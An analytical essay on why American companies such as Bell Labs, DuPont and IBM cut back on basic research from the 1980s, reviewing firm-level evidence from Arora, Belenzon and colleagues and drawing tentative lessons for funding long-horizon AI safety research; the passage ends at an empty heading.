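# The decline of corporate basic research and where long-horizon AI safety research should live

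## Why companies built research laboratories and then withdrew from science

The firms that build leading artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, do research on making AI safe, as do universities, nonprofit organisations and public bodies. Much of this work is useful quickly. For example, a better filter against dangerous requests can go into a company's next model. Some of it will take years and may not help any current product, but would benefit everyone if it succeeded, including the competitors of whoever paid for it. It is far from clear who will pay for this longer-term research or what sort of organisation should house it.

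Some long-horizon safety researchers, for example, try to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its answers, in enough detail that an inspector could tell when a model is concealing something. Others study how people can supervise a system that is better at a task than they are, including how to judge a long proof or a large program that none of them could have written. Partial results in either area can be useful early, and a full solution would be scientific knowledge that any developer could use.

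The problem of paying for long-horizon research is older than AI. For much of the twentieth century, large American companies did first-rate science in their own corporate laboratories, such as Bell Labs at the telephone company AT&T. From the 1980s they cut back on this research. The economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon, Andrea Patacconi and, later, Jungkyu Suh measured the decline and asked what had replaced the laboratories. They do not discuss AI safety, so any lesson for safety research is an inference from their work.

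Basic research aims to understand how something works, without a particular product in mind. Development turns existing knowledge into products and processes. For example, finding out how a neural network represents a statement it has learned is false would be basic research, and using that finding to help a chatbot make fewer mistakes would be development. The boundary is blurred, and Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi largely avoid fine distinctions in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, the 2018 version of their study. They treat papers in scientific journals as the sign of research and patents as the sign of development.

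### What a firm gets out of science

Basic research is an unusual purchase for a profit-seeking firm because its social value (what it is worth to everyone) can be large while its private value (what it is worth to the firm that pays) stays small. The gap comes from spillovers, the benefits of one organisation's research that go to others, including rivals. Economists use the term appropriability for how much of the benefit a firm can keep, which is usually little for a published law of nature.

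Firms still paid for research, most obviously because they wanted products. Sometimes a discovery becomes a product directly, but science can also help a firm decide where to look. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) describes how this worked at the drug company Merck in the 1970s. By screening compounds more or less at random, Merck's researchers had found a drug candidate that lowered cholesterol, and many of them were optimistic about it. Roy Vagelos, the new head of the laboratory, was doubtful because the compound did not seem to block any of the enzymes that make cholesterol and had side effects that nobody understood well. He instead backed a group that was targeting the enzyme controlling the slowest step in the process. In 1978 the group found that a common soil microorganism produced a substance active against that enzyme, and the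 resulting drug, lovastatin, was approved in 1987.

A firm also needs scientific expertise of its own to recognise and use outside research. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Cohen and Levinthal gave this expertise its name. Firms that do their own research and development (R&D) are better at using outside research, so part of the return on a laboratory comes from discoveries made elsewhere. Andrew Odlyzko made much the same case from inside Bell Labs in *We still need unfettered research* (1995), and added that researchers usually see technical possibilities sooner than business planners do. He wrote that the internet surprised few of the people who worked on data networks, and that many of them had tried to alert their managers, mostly without success.

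Allowing scientists to publish can also help companies attract talented ones, and published work reassures investors, government agencies and expert customers. Arora and colleagues note that drug companies routinely use clinical studies to convince doctors that a medicine works.

In a 1959 paper, "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research", the economist Richard Nelson considered which firms will pay for basic research. Nelson reasoned that when a firm can predict an invention and capture its full value in the market, the profit motive will produce about the right amount of research. Basic research meets neither condition, because its results often serve mainly as inputs to further research by others and turn up in unexpected places. Nelson's illustration was Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of cholera. The birds fell ill and recovered. Pasteur didn't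 want to waste them, so he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them. When they stayed healthy, he dropped what he was doing to find out why.

A firm with many lines of business has a fair chance of owning one in which an unexpected research result is valuable, "whatever direction the path of research may take", while a firm with one narrow line will probably have no use for it. The breadth of a firm's technology matters more than its size. Competition also discourages basic research, because a firm that cannot quickly patent a result must either keep it secret or watch rivals use it. Long delays and aversion to risk discourage it further. Nelson drew the uncomfortable conclusion that anyone who wants business to do more basic research must accept large, broad firms with something close to a monopoly in several markets.

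In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of this earlier argument but withdrew two assumptions. Courts had allowed patents on a good deal of science, and Nelson had come to see that many basic researchers start from a practical puzzle. At Bell Labs, for example, an amplifier worked for reasons its inventors had not predicted. Nelson had also grown impatient with treating universities merely as a remedy for market failures. Showing that firms do too little basic research does not establish that another institution would do it well.

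The 1959 argument, if extended to safety research, suggests that AI companies have weak commercial reasons to fund it. A reliable way to detect deception in one company's model would help its rivals about as much, and a firm that sells only AI models has few other products that could benefit from an unexpected discovery. Recruitment and reputation apply more readily as motives for safety research, but they favor work that outsiders can see and admire, which may not be the work that matters most.

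### From buying inventions to making them

The leading American companies of the 1870s and 1880s, such as the railroads and the telegraph company Western Union, relied mostly on inventions from outside. They used their own laboratories to test materials, check quality and evaluate what outsiders offered. The supply of outside inventions was good and improved over time. Inventors with ten or more patents accounted for 5 percent of all patents in 1870 and 25 percent of a much larger total in 1911. In 1885 T. D. Lockwood, head of the American Bell Telephone Company's patent department, was convinced that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors". The company did not emphasize internal R&D until 1907.

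Buying technology became harder as it became more complex. In the 1910s the chemical company DuPont tried repeatedly to start making viscose rayon, an artificial silk, from British patents, and failed each time. It had no one with the scientific and technical knowledge to understand the patents and put them to use, an ability known as absorptive capacity. DuPont eventually got its rayon through a joint venture with Samuel Courtauld & Company, the British firm that already knew how to make it.

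General Electric was motivated more by fear of other people's inventions. In the 1890s, its hold on electric lighting depended on one kind of bulb, Edison's carbon filament in a vacuum. Chemists in Europe then invented a mantle that made gas lamps a serious substitute, and a "glower" that needed no vacuum and was 50 percent more efficient. GE's rival Westinghouse acquired the American rights to the glower. GE's managers concluded that they could not control invention by others, and in 1900 they approved a proposal by the electrochemist Charles Steinmetz for a research laboratory. By 1913, the laboratory's scientists had produced a longer-lasting tungsten filament and the gas-filled bulb that became the industry standard.

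*The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, traces how some firms went further between the wars and began to invest in basic research. The chemical industry had 1,102 scientists in its laboratories in 1921 and 14,066 by the end of the Second World War. Antitrust enforcement also encouraged this investment by making it harder to grow by buying other companies. A large firm that wanted to grow therefore needed new products, and it often had to create them itself because universities and independent inventors had little to offer.

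The laboratories reached their height after 1945. At its peak in the late 1960s, Bell Labs employed 15,000 people, about 1,200 of them with doctorates, and fourteen of its alumni won Nobel prizes. DuPont's central research unit published more articles in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in the 1960s than MIT and Caltech combined. *The decline of unfettered research* (Odlyzko, 1995) retells a story from the physicist Henry Ehrenreich, who joined GE's laboratory in 1956 straight after his doctorate and asked for suggestions on what to study. His supervisor left the choice entirely to him and planned to judge his work by phoning people at Bell to ask how they thought he was doing.

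Odlyzko warns against reading too much into this story. GE was then keen on semiconductors, a new field in which almost any finding might be worth money. If Ehrenreich had taken up genetics, he would soon have lost his freedom to choose his research. Even companies with the most open laboratories were betting that their researchers' curiosity would lead to work related to the business.

### The retreat

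Corporate research often failed to repay the companies that funded it. Discoveries as big as nylon were rare, and the company that funded one did not always profit from it. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) built the first personal computer with a graphical interface in the 1970s, but Apple and Microsoft made the money from it. Xerox did earn well from the laser printer, which was close to its existing copier business. Managers also had to decide how much to protect research from the quarterly demands of the business divisions, and none found a lasting answer. Research needs that protection to survive, because it takes a long time to produce results and has few milestones that mean anything to a non-expert. But with too much protection, it drifts away from anything the company can sell.

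From the 1980s, companies increasingly cut back on science. In 1996 Bell Labs passed from AT&T to a new company, Lucent. IBM steered its researchers towards commercial applications in the mid-1990s, and Xerox spun off PARC in 2002. DuPont's scientists published around 749 journal articles as first authors in 1994 and 245 in 2015, while the company's annual US patent filings rose from about 1,600 in 1994 to nearly 3,500 in 2012. Under pressure from the activist investor Nelson Peltz, DuPont closed its central laboratory as a research unit in January 2016. Across American business, research fell from about 30 percent of R&D in 1985 to less than 20 percent in 2015.

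A division of innovative labour emerged instead, in which universities do the research, start-ups turn it into inventions, and large firms develop and sell them. In an early example, IBM contracted with Microsoft, then a small firm, in November 1980 for the operating system of IBM's personal computer. Microsoft built on the system of another small firm, Seattle Computer Products.

### Why it happened

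Arora and colleagues propose several causes in the 2019 chapter, but the evidence for them is uneven, and the group's position has changed. In *Killing the Golden Goose?*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2015) linked the decline to globalisation and to the narrower scope of firms, and tested both statistically. In the 2018 version, they discuss a longer list of causes but say they do not analyse them empirically. The evidence that companies withdrew from science is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why they did.

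The chapter's first explanation for the withdrawal is that research began to spill over to rivals faster, which it illustrates with a contrast from Odlyzko. Chester Carlson invented xerography, the process behind the photocopier, in 1937, and Xerox brought it to market in 1950. Hardly anyone else was interested, so Xerox had time to invent and patent a range of related techniques, and it kept the benefits to itself for over two decades. In 1987 two scientists at IBM's Zurich laboratory announced that they had discovered high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. Within weeks, groups at the University of Houston, the University of Alabama, Bell Labs and elsewhere had made important further discoveries. Had a large industry followed, IBM would have had to share the proceeds with the owners of the patents on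 those discoveries.

Two cases prove little, but some measurements support them. In earlier work cited in the chapter, the group counted how often rivals' patents refer to a company's scientific papers, and found that such spillovers rose greatly between 1980 and 2015. In 2015, however, Arora and colleagues had written that there was no evidence that companies were finding it harder to capture the returns from their research, and that stronger patent law had, if anything, made knowledge easier to protect. The later measurement deserves more weight, but patents multiplied over the same years, so a raw count of citations would have risen somewhat even if knowledge had become no harder to protect.

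Odlyzko argued more broadly that the success of research had made further research less valuable to companies. About ten times as much research was being done as at the end of the war, so no one stayed ahead for long. Companies also had a large stock of unused knowledge to draw on, and assembling products from existing parts paid better than looking for new principles. Steady progress elsewhere made some research pointless. Odlyzko wrote that a 25 percent improvement in a process might be worth no more than waiting six months for faster chips.

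Another possible cause is that firms narrowed. From the 1980s Wall Street pressed companies to shed unrelated businesses, and Nelson's argument implies that a company with fewer businesses has fewer places to use an unexpected result. Consistent with this, the 2015 tests found that firms whose sales became concentrated in fewer lines tended to cut their scientific papers. The stock market also came to value those firms' papers less, which did not happen at firms that broadened. But the average firm barely narrowed, with the index of sales concentration rising only about 6.5 percent between 1980 and 2007. Narrowing may therefore explain which firms cut most, but it can hardly explain why firms in general cut so much.

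The same authors measured globalisation by imports from China. Where these rose sharply, firms published less and spent less on R&D but patented more, perhaps because competition pushed them to protect existing knowledge rather than create more. The authors call this an association. Industries that had run short of radical ideas might also be the most exposed to cheap imports, and the decline began well before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

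Outside inventions became easier to buy. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let American universities own and license what they invented with federal money, venture capital funded start-ups, and stronger patents made it safer to trade in ideas. In a survey of more than 6,000 American firms, 49 percent of those that had innovated between 2007 and 2009 said their most important new product came from an external source. The growth of this market is well documented, but the claim that it caused the laboratories to shrink is a contestable conjecture. A firm that buys more inventions should need more scientists to judge them, as DuPont learned with viscose. Arora and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and find that firms that have published more papers draw on more recent science in their patents.

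The case for looser antitrust enforcement as a cause rests only on history and timing. The argument is that the threat of prosecution had pushed firms to invent what they could not acquire, and that they could acquire again once enforcement eased in the 1980s. The chapter does not test this. The 2015 paper argues against explanations based on specifically American regulation, because European firms also published less. This also seems to count against American antitrust policy as the main cause, though not as a contributing one. In a speculation relevant to AI, Arora and colleagues suggest that Google, Facebook and Amazon may come to see research as insurance against antitrust action, as DuPont and Bell did.

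The last explanation, impatient investors, is the one most often heard and perhaps the hardest to establish. Besides the case of Peltz and DuPont, there is that of IBM, whose former research director told the economists that the company had played down its scanning tunnelling microscope, which won two of its scientists a Nobel prize in 1986, for fear that the news would lower the share price. Shareholders did become more restless, and the average holding period on American exchanges had fallen to about four months by 2010. Odlyzko was unpersuaded, pointing to the browser company Netscape, which the market valued at $2 billion in 1995, when it had no profits and sales under $20 million. On this view, investors could wait when they saw a clear path from the technology to a market, which basic research seldom offers.

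The best evidence against the investor explanation comes from Europe, where privately held firms cut their publications at about the same rate as listed firms. Arora and colleagues take this to rule out stock-market short-termism, which seems too strong, because the European data cover only 1997 to 2007 and cannot show how shareholders affected American laboratories in the fifteen years before. Still, the comparison suggests that taking a company private would not by itself have saved its laboratory.

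## Firm-level statistics on the decline of corporate science

Arora and colleagues assembled the papers and patents of individual firms to test whether American companies in general withdrew from science. A few famous closures cannot settle the question, and neither can national totals, since research can fall as a share of R&D simply because companies without laboratories have joined the count. The goose in the title of their 2015 version, *Killing the Golden Goose?*, is a company's own scientific expertise, and the eggs are the inventions that come from it.

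The 2018 version covers listed American companies that spent money on R&D, had at least one patent and reported four consecutive years of accounts between 1980 and 2006. Arora and colleagues searched the Web of Science, a database of journals and conference proceedings, and found 452,297 scientific and engineering articles with at least one author who worked for one of these firms or a subsidiary. They give the number of firms as 4,068 in the introduction to the published article, but as 4,608 in the data section and summary table of the accepted manuscript. The smaller number is probably a misprint, because they also state that 2,535 firms, or 55 percent, published at least once, which fits a total of 4,608.

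### Fewer papers, more patents

Over the period, the average number of papers per publishing firm fell by about 60 percent, while the average number of patents doubled. Part of the drop came from new firms that published little. Comparing firms within the same industry shows that papers by publishing firms fell by nearly 40 percent a decade. Comparing each firm only with its own past shows a fall of about 20 percent. Roughly half of the decline therefore came from firms changing their behaviour, and the rest from a changing mix of firms.

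The table shows trends within individual firms over time, holding constant each firm's sales and its R&D spending in the previous year.

| Papers | Approximate change per decade |
|---|---|
| All publishing firms | −20% |
| Firms that already published in 1980–85 | −25% |
| All publishing firms, top quarter of journals by impact | −32% |
| All publishing firms, bottom quarter of journals | −2% (statistically zero) |
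| Drug companies | +23% |
| Drug companies, top quarter of journals | −28% |
| Energy companies | +4% |
| Energy companies that already published in 1980–85 | −29% |

Because of the controls, a trend of minus 20 percent means that a firm published 20 percent less than it would have a decade earlier with the same sales and R&D budget. A firm with a fast-growing budget could be part of this decline and still publish more papers than before.

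Arora and colleagues emphasise that the cuts fell on the best work, and the journal figures support this. The contrast is weaker when they sort papers by citations from other scientists. The number in the top quarter fell by about 14 percent a decade, and the number in the bottom quarter by about 8 percent. Drug companies are only a partial exception, because their extra papers appeared in less prominent journals. Energy companies are hardly an exception, because those with established research programmes cut back more than most.

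IBM is the study's most striking case. Its papers rose from 594 in 1981 to 1,212 in 1992 and fell back to 602 in 2006, while its patents climbed from 384 in 1980 to 3,626 in 2006. However, the 2019 chapter by Arora and colleagues, which redid the matching of papers to firms, reports about 1,900 IBM papers a year in the 1990s and about 1,750 a year in the 2000s. Both sources show the surge in patents, but only the first shows the collapse in papers, so IBM is weak evidence for a decline in corporate science.

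### What investors and buyers paid for science

The paper next estimated what a firm's scientific expertise was worth to it. There was reason to expect a positive value, because Griliches (1986) had found that manufacturers that devoted a larger share of their R&D to basic research were more productive in the 1970s.

They began with the stock market, using an equation of roughly this form:

log(market value) = *a* × log(publication stock) + *b* × log(patent stock) + other terms

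The other terms account for R&D, sales, assets and each firm's permanent characteristics. Publication stock is the firm's accumulated papers, weighted by citations and depreciated by 15 percent a year. Because the equation uses logarithms, *a* is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which market value is higher when publication stock is 1 percent higher. Both *a* and *b* can change over time.

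Multiplying the elasticity *a* by market value and dividing by publication stock gives the extra market value associated with one more paper. The average firm with an established research programme was worth $4,224 million and had a stock of 286 papers. In the first decade, *a* was 0.06 for such firms, so one more paper was associated with about $0.9 million (0.06 × $4,224 million / 286). A decade later, *a* had fallen to 0.02, which gives about $0.3 million at the same market value and publication stock.

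These dollar figures are rough. The first could plausibly be anywhere from $0.3 million to $1.5 million, given the statistical error in the 0.06. The equation also assumes a straight-line trend, which would make additional papers reduce a firm's value before the end of the sample. The direction of change is more certain. The decline appears in every industry examined except drugs, and is steepest for papers in leading journals, whose elasticity fell from 0.24 in 1980 to about zero in 2006.

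Arora and colleagues contrast this fall with the value of patents, which they describe as stable. In the stock-market estimates, however, that value was stable at around zero. With R&D, sales and assets controlled for, a firm's market value did not rise noticeably as its patent stock grew, either early or late in the period.

Acquisitions give a clearer contrast. The study relates the prices of 26,884 company acquisitions between 1985 and 2007 to the publications and patents of the companies bought. In deals up to 1997, the elasticity of price with respect to publication stock was 0.17. In later deals it was −0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The elasticity for patents was 0.07 in both periods, and excluding the technology bubble of 1999–2001 did not change the overall pattern. The evidence is weakened by the small number of publishing companies, since only 836 of those acquired,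 about 3 percent, had published anything by the time of the sale. Even among companies that published at some point, the typical stock was less than one paper.

The paper also tracks publications by the acquired companies' scientists for three years after the sale. It counts papers under the old company's name, and papers under the buyer's name if the author had published with the old company. Publishing did not change after purchases up to 1996, but it fell by about a third of the average after those from 1997 to 2004. Some of these scientists may have left, since papers written at a new employer would not count. That would still mean the buyer had failed to keep their expertise or had not wanted it.

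### Did research become less valuable to firms?

A firm might publish less because research benefits it less, because research costs more, or because it keeps more of its results secret. A drop in the number of papers is consistent with all three explanations, so the estimates of value are needed to distinguish between them.

If research brings a firm smaller benefits, the expertise it already has should lose value. If research costs more, that expertise should gain value, much as existing houses do when building new ones gets expensive. If the firm has merely become more secretive, the value should stay about the same. The measured value fell, so Arora and colleagues tentatively conclude that the benefits to firms declined by enough to outweigh any increase in costs.

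Costs may well have risen too, because discoveries may have become harder to make. The 2019 chapter cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues (2017) that keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Scientists did not become unusually expensive to hire, since in engineering, people with doctorates consistently earned around 50 percent more than people with only a first degree from 1973 to 2006. The regressions show only the net effect of all these factors.

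Secrecy is harder to rule out than this reasoning suggests, and the paper's table of predictions lists its effect on value as uncertain. If companies publish a smaller and less predictable part of what they know, papers become a worse measure of their expertise, and the statistical link between papers and market value weakens even if that expertise is as valuable as ever.

Incentives inside companies can have a similar effect. In 1989 IBM began requiring its scientists to earn between 25 and 50 percent of their performance points from patents. They patented much more and wrote far fewer "technical disclosures", IBM's reports of minor findings. A scientist who spends a month on a patent application instead of a paper may have done just as much research.

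Arora and colleagues reply that firms that wanted secrecy would withhold applied work first, because it is the most useful to competitors, whereas the papers that disappeared came mainly from leading journals, which carry mostly basic research. This argument is reasonable but not decisive because, as they acknowledge, a firm that has patented an applied result can publish it with little risk. Their acquisition data are stronger evidence, since a buyer that valued a company's scientists should have paid for them whether or not it planned to let them publish. The best evidence is the number of scientists employed, which does not depend on papers. General Electric's research laboratory employed 1,649 people with doctorates in 1979 and 475 in 1998, although the company's sales had quadrupled. At IBM, however, the number fell only from 1,300 to 1,200.

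The market and acquisition figures cannot show why research lost value. A firm with good prospects may have a high share price and also hire more scientists, without the hiring causing the high price. If investors had become too impatient to wait for returns from research, its measured value would have fallen even if its eventual usefulness to the firm had not. "Private value" in these studies means value as judged by investors and managers, who may be wrong.

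The paper also examines whether science itself had become less useful. References to scientific papers made up a growing share of the references in these firms' patents. The increase came entirely from firms that published, as the idea of absorptive capacity would predict. The average age of the cited papers stayed at about ten years. The paper infers from this that the private value of science declined but its social value did not.

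The evidence supports a narrower claim, that inventors still used recent science. Most of that science came from outside the firms, and the authors leave open whether the firms' own research had become less useful to them. Still, the narrower claim counts against the simplest defence of the cuts, that industry had stopped needing science.

### How large was the decline?

Counts through 2015 in the 2019 chapter make the decline look less like a mass exit of firms from science. Among firms with more than $100 million of accumulated R&D, 184 of 201 (92 percent) published at least one paper in 1980. By 2015 the share had fallen to 74 percent, but the number of such firms had nearly tripled, to 528 of 717. The number publishing more than ten papers a year also rose, from 111 to 214, while their share fell from 55 percent to 30 percent. Papers per $1 million of R&D fell only from 0.46 in 1980–85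 to 0.40 in 2010–15.

Other counts in the chapter look worse. Of the 902 firms that published in 2000, 671 published less in 2010. This method exaggerates the decline somewhat, because it counts a firm that went from one paper to none as a drop but leaves out firms that started publishing after 2000.

Of the ten firms that published the most papers in the 2000s, nine were still independent in the following years. Six of the nine, including Pfizer, General Electric and Intel, published more papers a year in 2010–15 than in the 2000s, and the other three published only slightly fewer. But papers fell relative to R&D spending at every firm except Pfizer, because R&D spending grew faster than the number of papers.

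Reorganisations also distort the records of individual companies. AT&T's output fell from 1,028 papers a year in the 1990s to 279 in the 2000s, but it had transferred Bell Labs to Lucent in 1996, and its R&D budget dropped from $4,083 million to $640 million in a single year. Lucent's own output then fell by almost half, so the laboratory did shrink, though AT&T's figures alone would overstate the decline.

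Official statistics measure spending and so avoid the problems with papers. The 2018 study by Arora and colleagues cites figures showing that basic research and applied research, which seeks new knowledge for a specific practical purpose, had together fallen to 21 percent of business R&D by 2009. However, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal agency responsible for the series, changed its method for 1998 and later years in a way that reduced the share it classified as basic research. NCSES warns in its latest release, *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026), that business figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Some of the long decline may therefore be an artefact of the method.

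The decline does not seem to have continued after 2015. Research made up 22 percent of the R&D that businesses performed in 2014, according to *Businesses spent $341 billion on R&D performed in US in 2014* (2016). Figures in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research and Development Funding and Performance* (2020) imply that research was also about 22 percent of the R&D that businesses funded in 2018. The 2019 chapter's lower figure for 2015, just under 20 percent, covers only research that companies both funded and performed. Because the three figures use different definitions, differences of a percentage point or two between them mean little.

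For applied research, the comparison extends to 2024. NCSES reports that businesses performed 65 percent of the country's applied research that year, or about $117 billion of the $180 billion total in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Total business R&D was $765 billion, according to SSTI's *Useful Stats*, so applied research made up about 15 percent of it. That share was 16 percent in 2014, though spending on applied research roughly doubled over the period, before adjusting for inflation. These figures also have a break in 2023, when some companies stopped reporting spending that did not meet the official definition of R&D. Even so, they look more like a plateau than a continuing decline.

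### Research that rivals can use

The studies so far measure the fall in private value but don't explain it. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) tested whether spillovers to rivals lead companies to do less research. For 800,000 papers by listed American firms from 1980 to 2015, it compared citations in rivals' patents with citations in the firm's own patents, which indicate that the firm used its research.

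Firms produced more research when their own inventions drew on it and less when their rivals' inventions did. Over the 35 years, a firm's research became more likely to be cited in both its own patents and its rivals' patents, but citations by rivals increased faster. The general growth in patenting does not easily explain the difference, since it would not obviously have raised rivals' citations more. In the version published in 2021, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer conclude that firms are likely to reduce the share of research in R&D as they become more sensitive to rivals using their science. In the earlier draft, they say only that this trade-off "may be related to" the decline, and the evidence supports little more than that. Patent citations also miss what competitors learn by reading a paper or hiring its author without filing a patent.

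Applied to AI safety, the result suggests that AI companies will be fairly willing to fund safety research that improves their own models, even if it takes years. They will be least willing to fund research whose main effect would be to make a competitor's model safer too.

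## How corporate research differs from university and start-up research

How much the loss of the corporate laboratories matters to the public depends on whether universities and start-ups can do the same work. Arora and colleagues argue in the 2019 chapter that they have not fully done so. Universities expanded, and their share of American research spending rose from 24 percent in 1985 to 34 percent in 2015. But their results are often insights that need much more work before anyone can use them. Arora and colleagues contend that start-ups and university licensing offices have been slower at that work than the corporate laboratories were.

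Other organisations took over much of the inventing. Fortune 500 companies won 41 percent of the R&D 100 awards, a yearly prize for new technology, in 1971 but only 6 percent in 2006. So the case for corporate laboratories has to be that they produced certain inventions that are hard for others to make.

### What the laboratories had

Corporate scientists worked on problems drawn loosely from a business. AT&T had reason to support Claude Shannon's information theory, the mathematics of how much a communication channel can carry, because it stood to gain the most from a more efficient network. Odlyzko wrote in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal* that Bell Labs' connection to the market was loose enough to allow long-term work, but still made its wild goose chases "less wild, more carefully targeted". A start-up also has a practical problem to solve, but it can rarely spend years on it.

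Universities could take on such problems, and did in wartime, but many did not want to continue. Harvard told the Navy in 1944 that it did not want to house an underwater sound laboratory, and Chicago wanted to stop managing the laboratory that had designed a reactor for making plutonium. After the war, federal money freed professors from depending on industry and largely paid for projects they proposed themselves. Research with a practical focus can also happen outside companies. Public agencies such as DARPA, the American defence research agency, fund research towards specific goals, and the chapter credits DARPA with contributing to the internet and satellite navigation.

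The second advantage was having several disciplines in one lab. The chapter's main example is the transistor, which controls an electric current using a semiconductor, a material whose behaviour depends on traces of impurities. Making one took physicists who understood how current moves through the material, and chemists and metallurgists who could purify it and then add the right impurities. In the 1940s, groups at Purdue University and General Electric were also trying to build electronics out of solids, but according to Arora and colleagues, only Bell Labs had the full team.

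Bell's metallurgists had gained some of their skill from a wartime government project, in which MIT's Radiation Laboratory chose AT&T's manufacturing arm to make semiconductor parts for radar. The work gave the metallurgists practice in purifying and treating semiconductors. A Bell team led by William Shockley invented the transistor in late 1947. Bell researchers also learned to grow crystals with the necessary junctions inside them, and in 1951 they developed a method of refining germanium until impurities made up as little as one part in ten billion.

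The chapter states that Shockley's transistor would have been impossible without both of these techniques. That cannot be true of the first transistor, which preceded the refining method by four years, though it may be true of later and better ones. The example shows that one organisation could both discover an effect and learn to make the materials it required. Nobody can tell from this example how long the transistor would have taken without Bell, but the efforts at Purdue and General Electric suggest that someone else might have invented it.

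Equipment and money mattered too. Carothers, the chemist who invented nylon, left Harvard for DuPont because it offered more time for research and better instruments. A Columbia physicist and a Bell researcher wrote the main theoretical paper on lasers together in 1958, but companies then moved faster than universities, partly because they had the engineering skills to build the devices. In a survey of 1963 physics journals, industrial scientists had written 71 percent of the American laser papers.

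### Whose papers inventors cite

Arora and colleagues tested whether corporate research is more practical than university research by looking at which scientific papers American patents cited between 1980 and 2006. Patents were about 11 percent more likely to cite a corporate paper than a university one, and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for weaker universities, more applied journals and differences between industries. They also cite a study by Michaël Bikard, who compared papers reporting the same discovery from a company and from a university and found that the corporate paper was 23 percent more likely to receive a patent citation.

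Bikard's comparison is more careful, but it supports a different conclusion from the chapter's. The discovery was the same in each pair, so the gap cannot come from companies choosing more useful problems. It must come from something else, such as how the company's scientists described the work or how much inventors noticed and trusted it. The 11 percent figure could reflect a better choice of problems, but the counts published with it include patents from the firm that wrote the paper, and a firm knows its own research best.

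Patent citations also don't measure most of what safety research is for, because a patent records an invention that somebody hopes to own. A paper that persuades developers to abandon a dangerous training method, or a test that every company adopts for free, might prevent a great deal of harm without leading to any patent. The citation gap is therefore weak evidence that company laboratories would do better safety research, even if it is decent evidence that they help inventors.

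### Did the decline slow economic growth?

The chapter opens with the suggestion that the decline of the corporate laboratories may help explain America's disappointing productivity growth. According to the economist Robert Gordon, output per hour grew by 1.79 percent a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.82 percent from 1920 to 1970 and 1.62 percent from 1970 to 2014. The period of fastest growth roughly matches the rise of the corporate laboratory.

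The start of the productivity slowdown doesn't fit well with the timing of the corporate retreat from research. Growth slowed from about 1970, when Bell Labs was near its largest, but companies didn't begin to retreat until the 1980s. Research also takes years to affect productivity, so any effect of the retreat would have come even later. A rival explanation is that discoveries are getting harder to make, and figures in the chapter show this in farming as well as in computer chips. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat kept growing at around 1.5 percent a year, while the number of researchers working on them grew by a factor of 3 to 25, depending on the crop. The retreat may have made the slowdown worse once it was under way, but the timing doesn't show by how much.

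### Benefits that went to others

The evidence is firmer that laboratories benefited people outside the companies that paid for them. Apple and Microsoft, which profited from the personal computer that Xerox's researchers built at PARC, were together worth more than $1.6 trillion by 2019, though not all of that value came from PARC. PARC also benefited from outside research, since it hired many of its staff from a publicly funded group at the Stanford Research Institute that had already developed the mouse and early versions of the graphical interface.

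To settle a government antitrust case in 1956, Bell agreed to license all its existing patents free of charge to any American firm. The agreement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all those in force in the United States, and most were for technology from Bell Labs. The chapter cites a 2017 study in which Martin Watzinger and colleagues used patent citations to estimate that later inventions building on this technology rose by an average of 14 percent.

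The increase was 21 percent outside telecommunications and came mainly from young and small companies. There was no significant increase within telecommunications, where Bell could still keep competitors out. Watzinger and colleagues also found that the extra invention by others more than made up for Bell's weaker incentive to invent. Bell had already done the research by then, so the decree mainly shows the value of opening up existing work. A company that expected such an order might do less research.

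For AI safety, the decree suggests that who does the research and who may use the results are separate questions. A company might be best placed to develop a safety method, because it has the models and the engineers, but it might still be a mistake to let that company control who uses the method.

### What companies take from universities

The substitution argument assumes that university research feeds into companies, if imperfectly. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* by separating the published knowledge, people with doctorates, and patented inventions that universities produce. They studied listed American companies between 1980 and 2015. They identified the science relevant to each firm by looking at the fields in which it had published and the technologies it had patented, and by comparing the text of doctoral dissertations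 with that of its patents.

The study relied on changes in federal research budgets that were predictable from the political make-up of the congressional subcommittees that set them. Each agency funds some fields more than others, and each firm depends on some fields more than others, so a political change in Congress alters the supply of useful science more for some firms than for others. These changes have little to do with technology, which matters because a breakthrough in batteries, for example, would increase research in universities and companies at the same time and make a simple comparison misleading.

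The table shows what happened when a firm's exposure to each type of university output rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation.

| University output | Firm's patents | Firm's papers | Firm's prominent scientists | Firm's profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Not compared here |
| Relevant people with doctorates | +53% | +22% | +9% | Higher |
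| Relevant university patents | −51% | −33% | −8% | Lower |

University inventions thus replaced corporate inventions, and firms that invented less also needed less research. The fall in profits suggests that many university inventions reached the market through start-ups that competed with established firms. Corporate research may therefore have declined partly because universities became better at inventing. The study does not establish whether total invention rose or fell.

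The directions of these effects are more believable than their exact sizes. The estimates would be biased if the same budget changes also affected firms in another way, such as through government contracts. The later journal version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, concludes that published papers produce little direct response at the time, on average. But the typical paper cited in a company's patent is about ten years old, according to the earlier work on patents, so a slow effect could be easy to miss. Papers also benefited companies more if they were in the life sciences or close to the technological frontier.

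If AI safety works the same way, universities may help companies more by training safety researchers than by publishing papers. But leading AI companies are near the frontier, so they may be unusually able to use published research.

### AI as an apparent exception

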